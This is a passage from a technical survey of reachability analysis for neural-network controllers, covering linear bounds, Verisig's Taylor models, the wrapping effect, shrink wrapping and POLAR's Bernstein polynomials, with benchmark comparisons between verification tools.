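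Shen and Chou's own tool, DiffReach, avoids the box by requiring the upper and lower bounds to have equal slopes. The network's output is then a linear map plus an interval, the same form as a linear Taylor model. DiffReach writes the state as c + Az + r, where z varies over a box and r over an error interval. It places this formula in front of the network as an extra layer and applies CROWN to the result. The action then depends on the same z as the state, and no relation between state variables is lost at the network's input. The disadvantage is that DiffReach can no longer choose the upper and lower slopes separately.

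immrax takes a different approach. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, replace a plant with n state variables by an embedding system with 2n, one for the lower end and one for the upper end of each variable's range. A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. The upper end of a variable therefore moves at the highest rate that this variable can have on the face where it equals its upper end, and the lower end moves at the lowest rate on the opposite face. One trajectory of the larger system encloses all trajectories of the original.

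In the small plant ẋ = u with continuous feedback, the interval bound on u would let the upper end of the range of x rise from 1 at a rate of 0.5. The linear bound with α = 0.5 gives u ≤ −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 at x = 1, so the upper end falls.

Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the effect of the link between state and action with a linear system:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂,  ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,  u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

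The goal is to find boxes, centered at zero, that no trajectory can leave. If u may take any value from its range over the box, no such box exists, even though the system is stable. Bounding u separately on each face proves that trajectories cannot leave boxes whose width in x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.25 times their width in x₂. Substituting the formula for u before computing the bounds cancels part of the x₁ term, so the second equation becomes ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂. This raises the upper limit on the ratio of widths to 2.5.

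When the controller is a neural network, CROWN's linear bounds replace the formula for u. Jafarpour and colleagues multiply the coefficients of these linear bounds by bounds on how strongly the plant responds to the action, and add the result to the plant's own dependence on the state. This requires differentiable plant equations. They tested their methods on a vehicle platoon with up to 200 state variables.

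### Exact encodings and extra directions

A mixed-integer encoding can represent an unstable ReLU exactly. It introduces a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and describes z = ReLU(y) by

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ hδ,  z ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces z = y, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0. For the small loop, an optimizer that maximizes x + u under these constraints finds exactly 0.5. In the worst case, it has to check both values of δ for every unstable neuron, so each such neuron doubles the number of combinations. The encoding also requires both the network and the plant to be piecewise linear. Julian and Kochenderfer mention earlier work that handled nonlinear plants by first approximating them with another neural network. Li and colleagues add that the solvers used for such encodings make little use of graphics processors.

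Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine exact and relaxed encodings. They use hybrid zonotopes, in which some of the ξᵢ can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations may connect the others. These sets can represent a ReLU exactly. The user limits the number of binary variables, and the method uses them for the neurons where a linear relaxation would add the largest triangles of spurious points and relaxes the rest. In their systems, recurrent ReLU networks represent both the controller and the plant.

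Choosing a better shape can also tighten the enclosure. A template polyhedron is the set of points x that satisfy dᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for a list of directions dᵢ. The user chooses the directions in advance, and the tool computes only the limits bᵢ. A box is the special case whose directions are the coordinate axes.

For Mountain Car, Julian and Kochenderfer bound the next position p⁺, the next velocity v⁺ and also their difference. Both p⁺ and v⁺ contain the current velocity v, which cancels when one subtracts them:

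v⁺ − p⁺ = −p + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3p).

Uncertainty about the current velocity therefore does not widen the bound on the difference, and the extra direction excludes corners of the box that the car cannot reach. Each additional direction requires another bound or, with CROWN, another backward pass. The number of useful directions tends to grow with the number of state variables.

### Where linear bounds are tight and where they are loose

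Linear bounds are fast to compute mainly because the computation consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can perform for many boxes at once. Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. They split a box along either its longest side or the side along which the linear bound changes most. For a vehicle with four state variables, immrax analyzed 625 pieces of the initial set in 4.6 seconds on an ordinary processor and in 0.095 seconds on a graphics processor. That version did not account for rounding errors.

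ReluVal tracks linear expressions through the network and splits the input when they are too loose. It took 73 seconds to find the possible actions in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's Mountain Car cells. Reluplex, an exact solver, took almost 16 hours and also reported three actions that occur only just outside the cells.

The method suits ReLU networks particularly well when the boxes are small, because many neurons are then stable and contribute no error. A wider box makes more neurons unstable and increases the error of each unstable neuron.

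According to Jafarpour and colleagues, when a function is smooth, halving the box's width roughly halves the excess of plain interval arithmetic but quarters the excess of a method based on derivatives. Interval arithmetic can still give tighter bounds in some cases. With x₁ and x₂ both between −0.1 and 0.1, it gives the exact range [0, 0.04] for (x₁ + x₂)², while linearization around the midpoint gives [−0.08, 0.08]. A tool can compute both enclosures and keep their intersection, which is also sound.

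DiffReach's results show how much the quality of linear enclosures varies between plants. Shen and Chou tested it on six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computation took about 0.2 seconds, and the enclosure of the position variables averaged 1.37 times the size of the region reached by 100,000 sampled trajectories. On a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its enclosures were much looser and in up to 95 percent of cases grew until the numbers overflowed.

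A robot arm with ten joints was harder for DiffReach because the position of its tip depends on the joint angles through many sines and cosines. Sampling found a horizontal range of 0.48 for the tip, while the enclosure was 0.84 wide. Dividing the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the width only to 0.74. The arm has 40 state variables, so halving each variable's range once would produce about a trillion pieces.

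## Verisig: turning the network into a hybrid system, then into Taylor models

Straight lines fit a sigmoid or tanh poorly over a wide range, but tools for differential equations could enclose curved functions long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, applies one of these tools to the closed loop. The first version, from 2019, rewrites the network as differential equations. Later versions replace each neuron with a polynomial and an error interval, which takes less time and gives tighter enclosures.

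### A neuron as a differential equation

The slope of the sigmoid σ at any point depends only on its value there: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). In the 2019 paper, Ivanov and colleagues use this fact to compute σ(x) by following a differential equation. They introduce an artificial time t and define g(t) = σ(xt). By the chain rule,

ġ = x·g(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(x).

Integrating this equation from g = 0.5 for one unit of time therefore gives the neuron's output. For x = 2, g initially rises at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and reaches 0.881 at t = 1. If x ranges from 1 to 2, the reachable set at t = 1 is [0.731, 0.881], which is the range of the sigmoid on that interval. The values of g before t = 1 don't correspond to anything in the network. Tanh works the same way, with ġ = x(1 − g²) and a starting value of 0.

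### The whole network as a hybrid system

The neurons in one layer do not depend on each other, so their equations can run in parallel. When the artificial clock reaches 1, all the results pass to the next layer at once. Hybrid systems can describe this behavior because they combine continuous motion with sudden jumps.

Suppose a network has L layers, the last of them linear and the others with N neurons each. Its hybrid system has L + 1 modes: one to load the inputs, one for each of the L − 1 hidden layers and one for the output. It has 2N states for the neurons, because each neuron needs one variable for its current value g and another for its weighted sum x, which stays constant within a mode. The system also tracks a clock and the output u. At each jump between hidden layers, it computes the new weighted sums from the finished values, resets every g to 0.5 and sets the clock back to zero.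 All layers reuse the same neuron states, so adding layers increases the number of modes but not the number of states.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons:

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

The network becomes a hybrid system with three modes and four neuron states. Let y₁ lie between 2 and 3, and y₂ between 1 and 2. All weights are positive, so u is smallest at (2, 1) and largest at (3, 2), which gives a range of about 5.69 to 6.49. The reachable set of u in the last mode is the same interval. The reachable set matches the network's output range for every sigmoid network, because the translation involves no approximation. Any over-approximation comes from the tool that computes the reachable set.

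The plant is already a hybrid system, so joining it to the network is simple. The plant runs for one control period and then jumps to the network's first mode. Physical time stops while the artificial clock runs through the layers, and the last jump passes the new action to the plant. The resulting single system describes the whole closed loop, and a general-purpose tool can analyze it without any special handling for the neural network.

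Ivanov and colleagues chose Flow*, a tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, because it could handle a few hundred states, or a few hundred neurons per layer. They also tried dReach, which could handle at most a few dozen variables.

### What an algorithm could decide

The 2019 paper also examines whether any algorithm could decide exactly if a sigmoid network maps every input in one given set to an output in another. The answers apply only to the network itself, not to a closed loop.

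Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities. It does not apply directly to the sigmoid, which contains an exponential. For a network with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues remove the exponentials by substitution. They first rescale the inputs so that rational weights become integers. Setting z = e^(−y) then turns an expression such as e^(−3y − b) into z³·e^(−b), which is a polynomial in z if e^(−b) is rational.

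The proof therefore requires that the weights be rational, that each input lie in an interval, and that e raised to each offset and to each rescaled interval endpoint be rational. Widening the input intervals slightly is a sound way to meet the condition on the endpoints, but adjusting an offset to meet its condition slightly changes the network.

The substitution fails with a second hidden layer because the first layer's output then appears inside another exponential. The problem becomes a statement about real numbers with exponentiation. An algorithm for deciding all such statements exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

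Reachability for these networks is also δ-decidable, a result that doesn't depend on a conjecture. This means that for any chosen tolerance δ above zero, an algorithm can establish either that the property holds or that it fails once the constraints are relaxed by δ. dReach offers this guarantee and Flow* does not, but Verisig uses Flow* because it could handle networks of useful size.

### Mountain Car and the quadrotor

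In Mountain Car, the controller earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² at each step, so harder acceleration loses more points. The usual standard for success is an average of at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Their network had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons each.

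They had to split the starting interval into 13 pieces, because the network acts very differently from different positions, which inflated the enclosure. Verisig proved the property for 12 pieces, taking between 8 and 24 minutes for each and about three hours in total. It failed on the remaining piece, from −0.6 to −0.59. That failure alone would have left the result "unknown", but a run from −0.6 then scored 88, so the property is false on that piece. They suspect that few training runs had started from that end of the interval and suggest retraining the network with more of them.

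The quadrotor follows a planned path among obstacles. Its network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses actions by solving an optimization problem. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan from any starting point up to 0.05 metres off it in each horizontal direction. The proof split the starting region into 16 squares and took about seven and a half hours of computation in all.

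The quadrotor was harder to verify than Mountain Car, mainly because its network picks one of eight fixed combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. When the enclosure contains states for which the network picks different combinations, Flow* has to follow each one separately, so the number of paths can grow exponentially over the 30 control steps.

A separate test used networks without a plant, with two to ten layers. Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers. A mixed-integer encoding that approximated each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

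### Taylor models

Most of the computation in solving a neuron's differential equation produces values that the network never uses. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) avoids solving the equation by approximating each neuron directly with a Taylor model, the representation that Flow* already used for the plant.

A Taylor model of a function f on a region D is a polynomial p together with an interval I, the remainder, such that

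f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The polynomial matches the value and derivatives of f at the center of D up to some degree, and the remainder covers the error. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) traces the idea to the mathematician Oscar Lanford around 1980. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino popularized it from 1996 onward and used it to enclose the orbits of asteroids.

Taylor models support ordinary arithmetic:

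(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)

(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂)

Int(p) is an interval that contains all values of p on D. If the product has terms above the chosen degree, the tool removes them and adds their range to the remainder. Equal terms with opposite signs cancel in the polynomial parts, as in ordinary algebra, but the remainders never cancel because they follow interval arithmetic.

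The small loop x⁺ = x + u shows the benefit if a smooth controller, u = −0.5·tanh(x), replaces the ReLU one. For x between −0.5 and 0.5,

tanh(x) ∈ x − x³/3 + [−0.0038, 0.0038]

x⁺ ∈ 0.5x + x³/6 + [−0.0019, 0.0019].

The next state therefore lies within [−0.273, 0.273]. The true range is [−0.269, 0.269], while interval arithmetic, which treats x and u as independent, gives [−0.731, 0.731]. At the next step, the tool inserts this polynomial into the formula for the loop, so the second state is again a function of the starting value of x.

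The polynomials take more computation as the number of variables grows. Neumaier counts (n + d)!/(n!·d!) coefficients in a polynomial of degree d in n variables. With six state variables and degree four, each quantity has 210 coefficients.

### From integration to expansion

For each neuron, the 2021 method applies the weights and offset to the incoming Taylor models to get a Taylor model for the weighted sum, then uses interval arithmetic to find an interval containing that sum. It expands the sigmoid around the midpoint of the interval, bounds the error using the next higher derivative, and substitutes the polynomial for the sum into the expansion. The interval is used only to choose the expansion point and bound the error, so the next layer still receives a polynomial.

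In an example from the article, the sum z lies between about 0.094 and 0.277. Around the midpoint c = 0.185, the sigmoid is approximately 0.546 + 0.248(z − c) − 0.011(z − c)². With unrounded coefficients, this quadratic is off by less than 0.00002 over this range.

Ivanov and colleagues found the new method about ten times faster, and at least as precise, on the 2019 case studies and two new ones. For cruise control, they divided the lead car's 20-metre range of starting positions into 20 pieces. Each piece took roughly 25 minutes, down from more than nine hours. The gain was smaller for the quadrotor, where the plant accounts for more of the computation. They also found that uncertainty about a car's starting speed loosened the enclosure far more than uncertainty about the lead car's position, so when the number of pieces is limited, it may be better to split the speed range first.

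Taylor expansions are accurate near the center of the range but lose accuracy quickly away from it. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the cubic x − x³/3 differs from tanh by at most 0.0000013, while the best pair of straight lines from the CROWN construction leaves a margin of about 0.00008 on either side. But between −1 and 1, the cubic is off by 0.095 at the ends and the lines by only 0.055. Beyond about 1.57, the series doesn't converge, so adding more terms doesn't help. This poor accuracy over wide ranges is one reason Verisig's users have to cut the initial set into small pieces.

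### The wrapping effect

Remainders also grow, however well the polynomial fits, because each step encloses the result in a new box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose a plant rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, and the initial set is an upright square with sides of length 1. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. The next step rotates this box, and the new box around it has sides of length 2. The width grows by a factor of √2 at every step, so after 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is still a square with sides of length 1.

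This growth is called the wrapping effect, and taking smaller steps does not prevent it. A rotation by an angle α, up to 90 degrees, widens the box by a factor of cos α + sin α. A full turn therefore widens it 16-fold in eight steps of 45 degrees and about 480-fold in 360 steps of one degree.

Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, shows that the effect can ruin the analysis of a stable system too. In her example, each new value is 1.8 times the previous one, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a nearly constant input. The true values settle around 14. Interval arithmetic adds the widths of the two terms even though one is subtracted, so an initial uncertainty of 0.1 grows to about 10³³ within 100 steps.

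Taylor models avoid part of the problem, because a linear polynomial can represent the tilted square exactly and higher degrees can represent curved sets. But the remainder is still an upright box, so the tool has to wrap it again after every rotation. With the 45-degree plant, a remainder of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, exceeds 1 after 107 steps. Neumaier therefore rejects an earlier claim that Taylor models practically eliminate the wrapping effect. Like older interval methods, Taylor models need additional techniques.

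The same thing happens inside a neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, which can rotate and stretch a set. The analysis then needs interval bounds before it can expand the activation functions.

### Preconditioning

*Verisig 2.0* adapts two techniques from the analysis of differential equations to limit this growth. The first, preconditioning, chooses better axes for the box.

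The points (s + 0.1r, s − 0.1r), with s and r between −1 and 1, form a thin strip along the diagonal with an area of 0.8. The smallest axis-aligned box around the strip measures 2.2 by 2.2, so its area is 4.84, about six times as large. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, a box fits the strip exactly.

For a general Taylor model, finding the best rotation is difficult. Ivanov and colleagues rely on the linear terms. They first rescale the variables to lie between −1 and 1, so that higher powers are never larger in magnitude than the variables themselves and the linear terms usually contribute most of the excess. The Taylor models for a layer's weighted sums can then be written as

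c + Mx + N(x) + I,

where c is constant, M is the matrix of linear coefficients and N contains the higher-order terms. A QR factorization splits M into QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, so Q only rotates or reflects, and R is upper triangular. The tool rewrites the model as c + Qz, with

z = Rx + QᵀN(x) + QᵀI.

In every layer, it expands the activation functions in terms of z and then substitutes the formula for z, which restores the dependence on x. For the diagonal strip, the factorization gives the 45-degree rotation.

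Preconditioning slows the growth but does not always stop it. Revol compared several related changes of coordinates on stable linear systems. In her tests with ten variables, the enclosures from all the methods diverged rapidly after 30 or 40 steps, including those from the method with the best theoretical bound, which recomputes the QR factorization at every step.

### Shrink wrapping

The second technique, shrink wrapping, removes the remainder by enlarging the polynomial part until it covers the whole original set. This helps even though the new set is at least as large as the old one.

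*Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives a simple example, in which the Taylor model x + [−0.1, 0.1], with x between −1 and 1, is multiplied by itself. The product is x² + [−0.21, 0.21], whose range is [−0.21, 1.21]. This range includes negative values, which a square cannot take, because Taylor model arithmetic treats the errors in the two factors as independent. Replacing the model with 1.1x before multiplying leaves its range unchanged but moves the error into the polynomial, so the two factors no longer vary independently. The product is then 1.21x², with a range of [0, 1.21].

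Verisig 2.0 uses the simplest version. If interval arithmetic shows that a state variable lies in [a, b], the new Taylor model for it is

(a + b)/2 + (b − a)/2 · xᵢ,

with a fresh variable xᵢ between −1 and 1 and no remainder. This discards all relations between the state variables. The diagonal strip, for instance, would become the box with six times its area, and boxing the rotating square in this way at every step would bring back the growth by √2. The tool therefore waits until the remainder is larger than 10⁻⁶ and also makes up more than 1 percent of the model's total range.

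The original version, by Makino and Berz, keeps the shape of the polynomial and scales it up by a calculated factor. Bünger found an error in the theorem behind it. In his counterexamples, the scaled set misses part of the set it was supposed to contain, so a proof based on it could be wrong. He corrected the method by scaling the region of the input variables instead of the polynomial's output. Verisig 2.0 does not depend on the faulty theorem, because its box is computed from bounds on the whole Taylor model and so necessarily contains that model.

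### The 2021 benchmarks

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on ten benchmarks, some with more than one network, making 17 problems in all. They compared it with their earlier Taylor-model version of Verisig, with ReachNN*, which fits polynomials to sampled outputs of the network, and with NNV, which represents the network's outputs by polyhedral sets. Verisig 2.0 can process the neurons in a layer in parallel, because they depend only on the previous layer. The table gives some of the running times in seconds. A "2 × 20" network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each.

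| Benchmark | Network | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | tanh, 2 × 20 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| B5 | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| TORA | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | unknown | crashed |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | not supported |
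| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | unknown | not supported |
| Quadrotor | tanh, 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | not supported |
| Racing car | tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | not supported |

Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the 17 problems, and the earlier version verified 11. The remaining problem, B2 with a tanh network, has a plant with only two state variables, but no tool could verify it. Verisig 2.0 verified the same plant with a sigmoid network in six seconds, so a problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

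The earlier and new versions of Verisig both pass Taylor models through the network, so comparing them best shows what preconditioning and shrink wrapping contribute. Even on one core, the new version was more than five times faster on B5 and solved problems that the old one could not. It was slower on the small Mountain Car network because most of that computation concerns the plant. Using 40 cores helped most with wide networks, such as the one with 200 neurons per layer.

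ReachNN* supports only plants without mode switches. Its sampling gets harder as the number of variables grows, which is consistent with its very long running time on TORA, a plant with four state variables. It was the fastest tool on B5, which has three. NNV verified none of the problems it was run on, but its method is designed for ReLU networks, and none of these benchmarks contains one.

The racing car is difficult because the formula for each of its sensor's 21 laser distances depends on which wall the beam hits. If the enclosure contains positions from which a beam could hit different walls, the tool has to follow each case separately. The 15-fold speedup over the earlier version may depend on the settings or on the particular network, since the journal article reported less than an hour per piece for the earlier version on a similar racing problem.

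These times are from 2021. Three tools in the 2026 competition needed only a few seconds for cruise control, but they solved a different version of the problem on different hardware.

### Smooth activations and further uses

Verisig and Verisig 2.0 accept only sigmoid and tanh networks. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so no Taylor expansion can cover both sides of that point. Ivanov and colleagues suggest, as future work, replacing ReLU with a similar smooth function. A proof about the smooth network would apply to the original only if the remainder also covered the difference between ReLU and its replacement.

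Larger networks also make the remainders grow faster, as Ivanov and colleagues observed on Mountain Car. Shrink wrapping helps less when there are many variables, because a box then loses more of the relations between them.

Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, met this problem when they extended Verisig to controllers that compute each action by gradient descent instead of using a trained network. The planned future actions become additional variables, and every descent step is another step through which the enclosure has to pass. For these variables, they keep the polynomial and turn only the remainder into a new variable:

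p + (a + b)/2 + (b − a)/2 · zᵢ, where [a, b] is the remainder and zᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

Converting a remainder into a variable does not itself lose precision, but each conversion adds another variable. After each descent step, the tool therefore bounds the terms that contain old variables and moves these bounds back into a remainder. POLAR uses a related method, carrying remainders forward in symbolic form.

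Le and colleagues report that the enclosures would have been too loose for verification without their version of shrink wrapping. With it, enclosing five seconds of motion took about 70 minutes for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane and about five and a half hours for a pole on a cart. The quadrotor's initial positions varied by only a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction.

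## POLAR and other polynomial enclosures

Verisig's Taylor expansions need derivatives, which ReLU lacks at zero. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses Bernstein polynomials instead, which need only a function's values. Verisig's remainders also grow from layer to layer, and to limit this growth, *POLAR* postpones the step that turns remainders into boxes.

### The algorithm and its Bernstein polynomials

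Like the later versions of Verisig, POLAR passes Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. The difference lies in how it approximates each activation function on the interval [a, b] that contains the neuron's weighted sum. Verisig always uses a Taylor expansion, while POLAR can also use a Bernstein polynomial. For a function f and degree k, this is

B(x) = Σ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ(1 − t)^(k−i), with t = (x − a)/(b − a),

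where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. The formula takes the values of f at k + 1 evenly spaced points and averages them with weights that depend on x. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Since no derivative appears, f only has to be continuous.

To bound the error, POLAR cuts [a, b] into m equal segments and measures the gap between f and B at each midpoint. Away from the midpoints, it relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steep f can be. The Bernstein polynomial obeys the same limit. From a midpoint to the end of its segment, each of the two functions changes by at most L(b − a)/(2m), so the remainder is [−ε, ε] with

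ε = largest gap at a midpoint + L(b − a)/m.

More segments make the remainder smaller, but the bound is sound with any number of them.

If the activation is smooth, POLAR also computes its Taylor expansion. It substitutes the Taylor model of the weighted sum into both polynomials and keeps the result with the smaller remainder. Huang and colleagues point out that comparing the two before the substitution would not be enough. The substitution also passes the incoming remainder through the polynomial, whose coefficients can enlarge it, so the more accurate approximation of the activation does not always give the smaller remainder.

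### ReLU between −1 and 1

For ReLU on [−1, 1] with degree 2, the three sampled values are 0, 0 and 1. Only the last term of the formula survives:

B(x) = (x + 1)²/4.

The general error bound is poor here. With ten segments, the largest gap at a midpoint is about 0.20, at x = ±0.1, and the Lipschitz term adds another 0.20. The resulting band extends about 0.40 on each side of the polynomial, for a total width of 0.80, whereas two parallel lines enclose the same ReLU in a band of width 0.5.

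A special rule for ReLU does much better. ReLU is convex, and a Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function, so the remainder only has to extend downward. The slope of B stays between 0 and 1, while ReLU has slope 0 left of zero and slope 1 right of it. The gap therefore grows up to x = 0 and shrinks afterward, and its largest value is simply B(0) = 0.25:

ReLU(x) ∈ (x + 1)²/4 + [−0.25, 0].

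This band is half as wide as the linear one. In the small loop, the second neuron satisfies ReLU(−x) ∈ (1 − x)²/4 + [−0.25, 0], and the action becomes

u ∈ −0.5·(x + 1)²/4 + 0.5·(1 − x)²/4 + [−0.125, 0.125] = −0.5x + [−0.125, 0.125].

The squares cancel, and the next state is

x⁺ ∈ 0.5x + [−0.125, 0.125], which lies within [−0.625, 0.625].

The true set is [−0.5, 0.5], and parallel lines gave [−0.75, 0.75]. Linear bounds with a lower slope of 1 happened to give the exact next set, but their margin around the action at any single state was ±0.25, twice the margin here.

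With degree 1, the Bernstein polynomial is the line (x + 1)/2 and the remainder is [−0.5, 0], which gives the strip between the two parallel lines. The error halves to 0.25 at degree 2, then falls more slowly, to 0.19 at degree 4, 0.14 at degree 8 and 0.10 at degree 16, because the polynomial is smooth and the function has a corner. As with linear bounds, splitting the interval at zero removes the error.

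### Symbolic remainders

Suppose a layer receives two errors e₁ and e₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and computes their sum and difference. The next layer adds these two results to get (e₁ + e₂) + (e₁ − e₂) = 2e₁, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The wrapping effect occurs inside the network if a tool converts the errors to intervals after each layer. The tool then gets [−0.2, 0.2] for both the sum and the difference, and [−0.4, 0.4] for their total, which is twice the true width.

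POLAR avoids it by storing the original interval together with the matrix that acts on it. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i, and let Qᵢ be the diagonal matrix of linear coefficients in the polynomials that replace the layer's activations. A remainder I₁ at the network's input then reaches the end of layer i as

QᵢWᵢ ⋯ Q₂W₂Q₁W₁ I₁.

POLAR multiplies the matrices first and applies the product to the box only when it needs an interval. Each layer also adds a new remainder, which POLAR stores and multiplies in the same way. Huang and colleagues adapted this technique, called symbolic remainders, from earlier work on differential equations.

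The technique covers only the linear part of each activation's polynomial, so POLAR still evaluates a remainder as an interval when it enters a squared or higher term. The technique also adds some computation, because each layer has to update the stored matrices of all the layers before it. The number of these updates grows with the square of the network's depth, which matters little for controllers with three or four layers.

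### What each technique contributes

Huang and colleagues ran POLAR on 28 problems, most of them from earlier papers, and it settled all of them. On average, it was eight times faster than the next fastest tool. It took three seconds on one of the problems, B2 with a tanh network, which no tool in the Verisig 2.0 comparison had settled.

The hardest problem was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a sigmoid network with three layers of 64 neurons. Its three position and three velocity variables could each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its altitude had to be between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control steps. POLAR proved this in 21 minutes. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps, and in the fourth its remainders for the network's output reached 10¹⁵.

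They then repeated the quadrotor analysis with each technique switched on or off. The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 steps for polynomials of degree 4. The radius is half the width of the initial range.

| Initial radius | Taylor only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |
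| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement, a factor of five to eight. They also save time when the sets are large, because a tighter enclosure is easier to propagate. With both techniques on, POLAR never used a Bernstein polynomial at a radius of 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.4 it used one for only about 3 percent of the neurons it processed, but that was enough to complete a proof that failed without them. This network uses sigmoids. For a ReLU neuron whose input can have either sign, POLAR can only use a Bernstein polynomial.

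Running time depends much more on the size of the initial set than on the network. POLAR also verified the quadrotor with networks of up to five layers and up to 200 neurons per layer, using an initial set of radius 0.05. With the original network, increasing the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 tripled the running time.

### POLAR-Express and the 2023 comparison

POLAR first used its special rule for ReLU in the 2022 competition. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) made the rule part of a new version of the tool. If the neuron's input cannot change sign, the tool uses the exact function, x or 0, with no remainder. Otherwise it uses the Bernstein polynomial and the value at zero. On a network with three layers of 100 ReLU neurons, the rule cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and tightened the enclosure.

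POLAR-Express can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel. With 12 threads, the network part of the quadrotor analysis fell from 809 to 317 seconds, but the plant part still took about 200 seconds. On networks with only 20 neurons per layer, managing the threads sometimes took more time than parallel processing saved.

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on 30 problems. It settled all 30, proving 26 reach or safety properties and disproving four reach properties. The table shows some of the harder problems, with total times in seconds. The last column is for the verifier α,β-CROWN, which bounds the network, combined with Flow*, which encloses the plant.

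| Problem | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach | α,β-CROWN + Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2, tanh | 1.8 | unknown | crashed | unknown | unknown |
| Cruise control | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | unknown | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 46 | unknown | 34 | 37 | unknown |
| Attitude control | 8.6 | unknown | 1.9 | 20 | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 529 | unknown | unsound result | unknown | unknown |

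Of the two tools not shown, NNV settled none of the 30 problems. RINO, which accepts only smooth activations, was fast on small plants but stopped three times with a division by zero. CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on docking and attitude control. On the quadrotor, CORA's computed sets failed to contain some simulated trajectories, so that version of the tool or its setup had an error.

The docking result is for the 2023 version of the problem, in which every trajectory started with exactly the same velocity. That made it easier than the full docking problem in the 2026 competition, which no tool solved. Wang and colleagues also treated the position-dependent speed limit as an extra state variable with its own differential equation.

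Some of these comparisons are less informative than they look. The POLAR-Express developers chose the settings for every tool, although they say they looked for the best ones. They timed JuliaReach's first run, which took close to 20 seconds on almost every problem, whereas the tool by default reports a second run after a warm-up. The combination of α,β-CROWN with Flow* passed only the range of the network's output to Flow*, which discarded the relation between state and action that CROWN-Reach now keeps. Its poor results reflect that loss and are little evidence about linear bounds themselves.

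The comparison with the original POLAR is also puzzling. According to Wang and colleagues, the new tool running on a single thread is identical to POLAR when the network contains no ReLU. Yet on the cruise control benchmark, which uses a tanh network, POLAR took 312 seconds in the earlier article, while the single-threaded new version took less than five seconds on a similar processor. Different settings or a different version of the problem probably explain most of that gain.

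These times are from 2021 to 2023. Sasaki and colleagues list four entrants for the 2026 competition, and neither POLAR nor Verisig is among them, so the competition's results cannot show how POLAR-Express compares with current tools.

### Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

Before POLAR, several tools ignored the network's layers and fitted a single polynomial to its inputs and outputs. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, ran a ReLU network on sample states from the current enclosure and fitted a polynomial by least squares.

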